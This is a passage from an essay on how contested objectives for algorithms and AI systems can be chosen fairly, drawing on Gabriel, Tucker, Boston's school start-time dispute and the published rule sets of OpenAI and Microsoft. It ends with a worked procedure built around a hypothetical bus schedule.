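In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) applied several of these ideas to AI. He distinguishes between systems that follow people's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by their behaviour, preferences they would ideally have, interests, and values. Gabriel argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral views would endorse on reflection, instead of trying to identify the true moral principles. He considers three ways to find fair principles. People might reach an overlapping consensus on something like human rights, choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society, or combine their views using social choice theory.

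*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), which Gabriel wrote with Vafa Ghazavi, adds that a global consensus would have little value without deep and inclusive discussion, because people have a right to influence these matters and nobody has a monopoly on the truth. The paper also cites a finding that AI ethics guidelines tend to converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. This agreement may be limited, because people can mean quite different things by fairness.

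Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in experiments published in 2023. Participants played a group game from unequal positions and chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could help either the players who would produce the most or those who were worst placed. People who chose before learning their own position favoured the worst placed more often than people who already knew it. This supports Rawls somewhat against Harsanyi. But people behind the veil didn't all choose the same principle, so a developer couldn't present either one as the principle everybody would choose.

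In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two common targets for AI: following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that developers can't justify either one to everyone the systems affect, because those people have different beliefs about value. They would instead align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Waldron can say what that process is for the citizens of one country, but the users of a chatbot have no common legislature, so somebody would first have to decide who takes part and how they reach a decision.

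Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that people need to agree on values. They suggest letting communities set different norms for the AI systems they use, and concentrating on managing the conflicts. This seems right for a chatbot's sense of humour, but it helps less when a community treats some of its own members badly, or when an AI agent working for one community affects people in another.

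### Tucker's conditions for handing over an objective

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature should only give an objective to officials whom voters can't remove if it can state the goal clearly and monitor the results, if the public's preferences are reasonably settled, and if the officials won't have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. There should also be a reason to expect that politicians would otherwise break their promises, such as the temptation to cut interest rates before an election.

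The first three conditions sort public decisions roughly as follows:

| Decision | Clear goal that people can monitor | Settled preferences | No large distributional choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping inflation near 2 per cent | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Choosing treatments for a health service | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Setting school start times | Yes | No | No |
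| Putting a price on carbon emissions | Partly | No | No |
| Choosing the weights in GDP+ | No | No | No |

Inflation gets only "mostly" in the last column because central banks have sometimes bought huge amounts of bonds, which raises the prices of assets that richer people tend to own.

Governments can divide the mixed cases between politicians and experts. The body that advises Britain's National Health Service on new treatments long had a usual limit of £20,000–£30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. In December 2025, British ministers agreed to raise this range to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. A higher limit favours patients who need new drugs over patients who need other care funded from the same budget. Tucker's conditions suggest that elected politicians should set the limit and experts should apply it, though a trade negotiation is an unusual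 setting for that decision.

Futarchy divides the work in a similar way. But if each new majority changed the weights in GDP+, nobody could rely on the objective for long, and delegation would no longer provide the commitment Tucker wants from it.

### Boston's school start times

Boston staggers its schools' start times so that each bus can serve several schools. In 2017 the school district worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose routing program had already let it run 50 fewer buses. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin describe the project in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). Their method could search for start times under several competing objectives and show officials the trade-offs. The district wanted later starts for teenagers, whose health suffers from early mornings, as well as earlier finishes for young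 children and lower costs.

In December the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved a policy with these priorities. The district then published new start times, which would have raised the share of high-school students starting at 8:00 or later from 27 to 94 per cent. But most schools would have had to change times, and many elementary schools would have started at 7:15, in some cases about two hours earlier. Parents protested that they couldn't rearrange their jobs and childcare, and the superintendent withdrew the schedule about two weeks after announcing it.

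The district had asked thousands of families and staff for their views beforehand. But a parent who says that teenagers should sleep later hasn't agreed to a 7:15 start for their own six-year-old. Like Lindblom's car buyer, many people discovered what they valued only when they saw a particular schedule. Individual schools were also unlikely to win an appeal, because changing one school's start time could take buses away from others, so parents could realistically only attack the whole plan.

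The protest acted as a veto and left the old schedule in place. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in the *Boston Globe* that the algorithm had done what officials asked. They also pointed out that the old schedule gave better times to whiter and wealthier schools. The teenagers who would have slept longer had less influence than the parents who filled the meetings.

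### Published rules for language models

AI developers now publish rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It consists mostly of rules and defaults rather than an objective function, but OpenAI trains its models to follow it, so the rules affect which answers score well in training.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send comments. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed some passages as a result. The company does not describe an appeal process that would let outsiders overturn a decision.

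OpenAI says benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal on their own initiative. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The models should follow instructions from developers and users, within hard rules that neither can override. In OpenAI's example, when a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write the plan without asking the user to justify it ethically.

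This resembles Haybron and Tiberius's deference to each person's own values, but they were writing about a person's own life. A tobacco company also affects its customers, who aren't in the conversation. Some people would write the plan out of respect for the user's freedom, and others would refuse for the sake of future smokers. OpenAI's choice between these positions may well be defensible, but it isn't neutral.

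OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy. He writes that few people would disagree with the five values, but that the values often conflict. Under the new version, the model should consider how a user might feel after thinking longer, for instance before sending an angry email, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

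Mowshowitz also noticed a less prominent change. Users can now explicitly override OpenAI's rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which they couldn't do before. He regrets this, though he adds that, according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. Side effects often fall on people other than the user, and those people had no say in the change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. OpenAI also admits, she reports, that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so even people who approve of the rules can't be sure the models will follow them.

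Microsoft published a 37-page draft AI code of conduct in September 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on it. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and a revised version should guide development from 2027. The public can therefore object to the actual text before it affects a model, though Microsoft decides which objections to accept. Boston's families, by contrast, gave their views before there was a schedule to look at.

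Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Waldron's argument weakens the comparison, because Boston's parents could pressure a mayor who needed their votes, while people who dislike a company's rules can only comment or take their business elsewhere. Leaving is a real option for users, but it doesn't protect someone whose files are deleted by another person's AI agent. Legislatures could give the most important hard rules more authority by enacting them into law.

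### A procedure for contested objectives

Boston might have kept more of its plan if officials had shown people the choices sooner. Suppose a smaller district, with 10,000 teenagers and 16,000 young children, has five possible schedules:

| Schedule | Teenagers starting at 8:00 or later | Young children starting before 7:30 | Yearly saving | Longest ride for disabled pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
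| 1 (current) | 30% | 5% | None | 55 minutes |
| 2 | 90% | 40% | $6 million | 60 minutes |
| 3 | 70% | 15% | $2 million | 55 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | $1 million | 55 minutes |
| 5 | 95% | 10% | $7 million | 110 minutes |

The district should start by listing its options and the people they affect, including teenagers and bus drivers. Otherwise it may separate decisions that should be made together. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that decides how many lanes to reserve for shared cars and only then sets the tolls, although each choice changes the effect of the other. Similarly, Schedule 2 would be much easier on parents if the district spent some of the savings on childcare, but nobody will find that out if a different department plans the childcare.

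The district should then fix people's rights as constraints, before anyone sees the scores. Schedule 5 does very well in every column but the last, which shows that some disabled pupils would be on a bus for almost two hours. If long rides were only one term in the objective, $7 million in savings might outweigh them. If the district chose a limit after seeing the savings, it might be tempted to pick two hours. A one-hour limit excludes Schedule 5. These constraints should be few, and preferably ones that people with different outlooks can endorse. Waldron would want elected representatives to choose them. He argued in a 2006 article that legislatures in a healthy democracy should have the last word on rights, because people disagree about rights too.

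Next, the district should write down the rival welfare functions. Suppose health campaigners rank the schedules by the first column of figures, parents by the second and taxpayers by the third. The district could invite such groups to submit rankings or ask the public, much as Conitzer describes in *Determining the objective (function)* for weights in kidney exchange. OpenAI says that real consensus was often possible on its Spec, especially once people had written down the trade-offs precisely. Vagueness can help people agree, as Coyle and Weller argue, but a bus timetable has to give exact times. Boston's unanimous agreement on priorities broke down after the times were published.

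The district can now find where the functions rank different options first. All three groups prefer Schedule 3 to Schedule 4, so it can drop Schedule 4 without resolving the disagreement about values. Schedules 1, 2 and 3 remain, and more computation will not show which of them is best.

An accountable body, such as an elected school board, should make that choice. The decision fails two of Tucker's conditions, so the analysts shouldn't make it, and people made worse off by it need to be able to vote out whoever did. The board would learn that moving from Schedule 3 to Schedule 2 gives 2,000 more teenagers a later start and saves another $4 million, but gives 4,000 more young children a very early start.

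The board should publish the weights its choice implies. If it picks Schedule 3 over Schedule 2, it is treating a very early start for a young child as at least half as bad as an early start for a teenager, and more than half as bad if it gives the $4 million any weight. Parents and teenagers can then argue about the figure. The board should also publish what it left out and why. Laufer and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from a model alone whether its designers omitted something carelessly or on purpose. Weyl wants outsiders to be able to alter such systems, which they can hardly begin to do without this information.

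Finally, the board should set out when and how the objective can be revised. Some objectives do harm only with repeated use. Laufer and colleagues cite software that sent police to places where they had recorded crime before, which could produce more records from the same places and send even more police there. With a review after three years, or sooner if enough families petition for one, the losing side would know when it can try again. Families also need a quicker way to appeal plain mistakes, such as a bus stop on the wrong side of a motorway, without reopening the argument about values.

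### Objections to the procedure

Hanson would probably find this slow and inconsistent. The board might treat a child's early start as half as bad as a teenager's this year and twice as bad in its next decision. Because the weights are public, people could see the inconsistency, but nobody would have to correct it. He would rather have representatives vote once on a general measure. He would also distrust the district's own forecasts of the savings, but betting markets could supply those forecasts without changing the rest of the procedure.

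Lindblom would doubt that parents can rank schedules by a single column of a table. A family may care most about whether a grandmother can still collect the children, and whoever chooses the columns has already excluded that. The district can reduce the problem by letting outsiders add columns, but each new one makes the table harder to read. Politicians who need a vague compromise to hold a coalition together will also resist writing anything down.

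People who favour a formal aggregation rule would say the board's own voting habits now determine the result. If each of the three groups had one vote, Schedule 2 would win by two to one. Nash bargaining would keep Schedule 1, because parents lose under both of the others. A board looking for a compromise might choose Schedule 3. A board that committed to a rule before seeing the options would be harder to accuse of favouritism. But the groups aren't equally large, so the board would have to decide how much each one counts.

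Someone who wants to act only where rival functions agree would accept dropping Schedule 4 but object to imposing Schedule 2 on parents who rank it last. Sen's view was less restrictive, since he didn't think that being unable to rank two options was a reason to keep the existing one. If the board needed every group's consent to change anything, it would keep Schedule 1, and most teenagers would still start school before 8:00.
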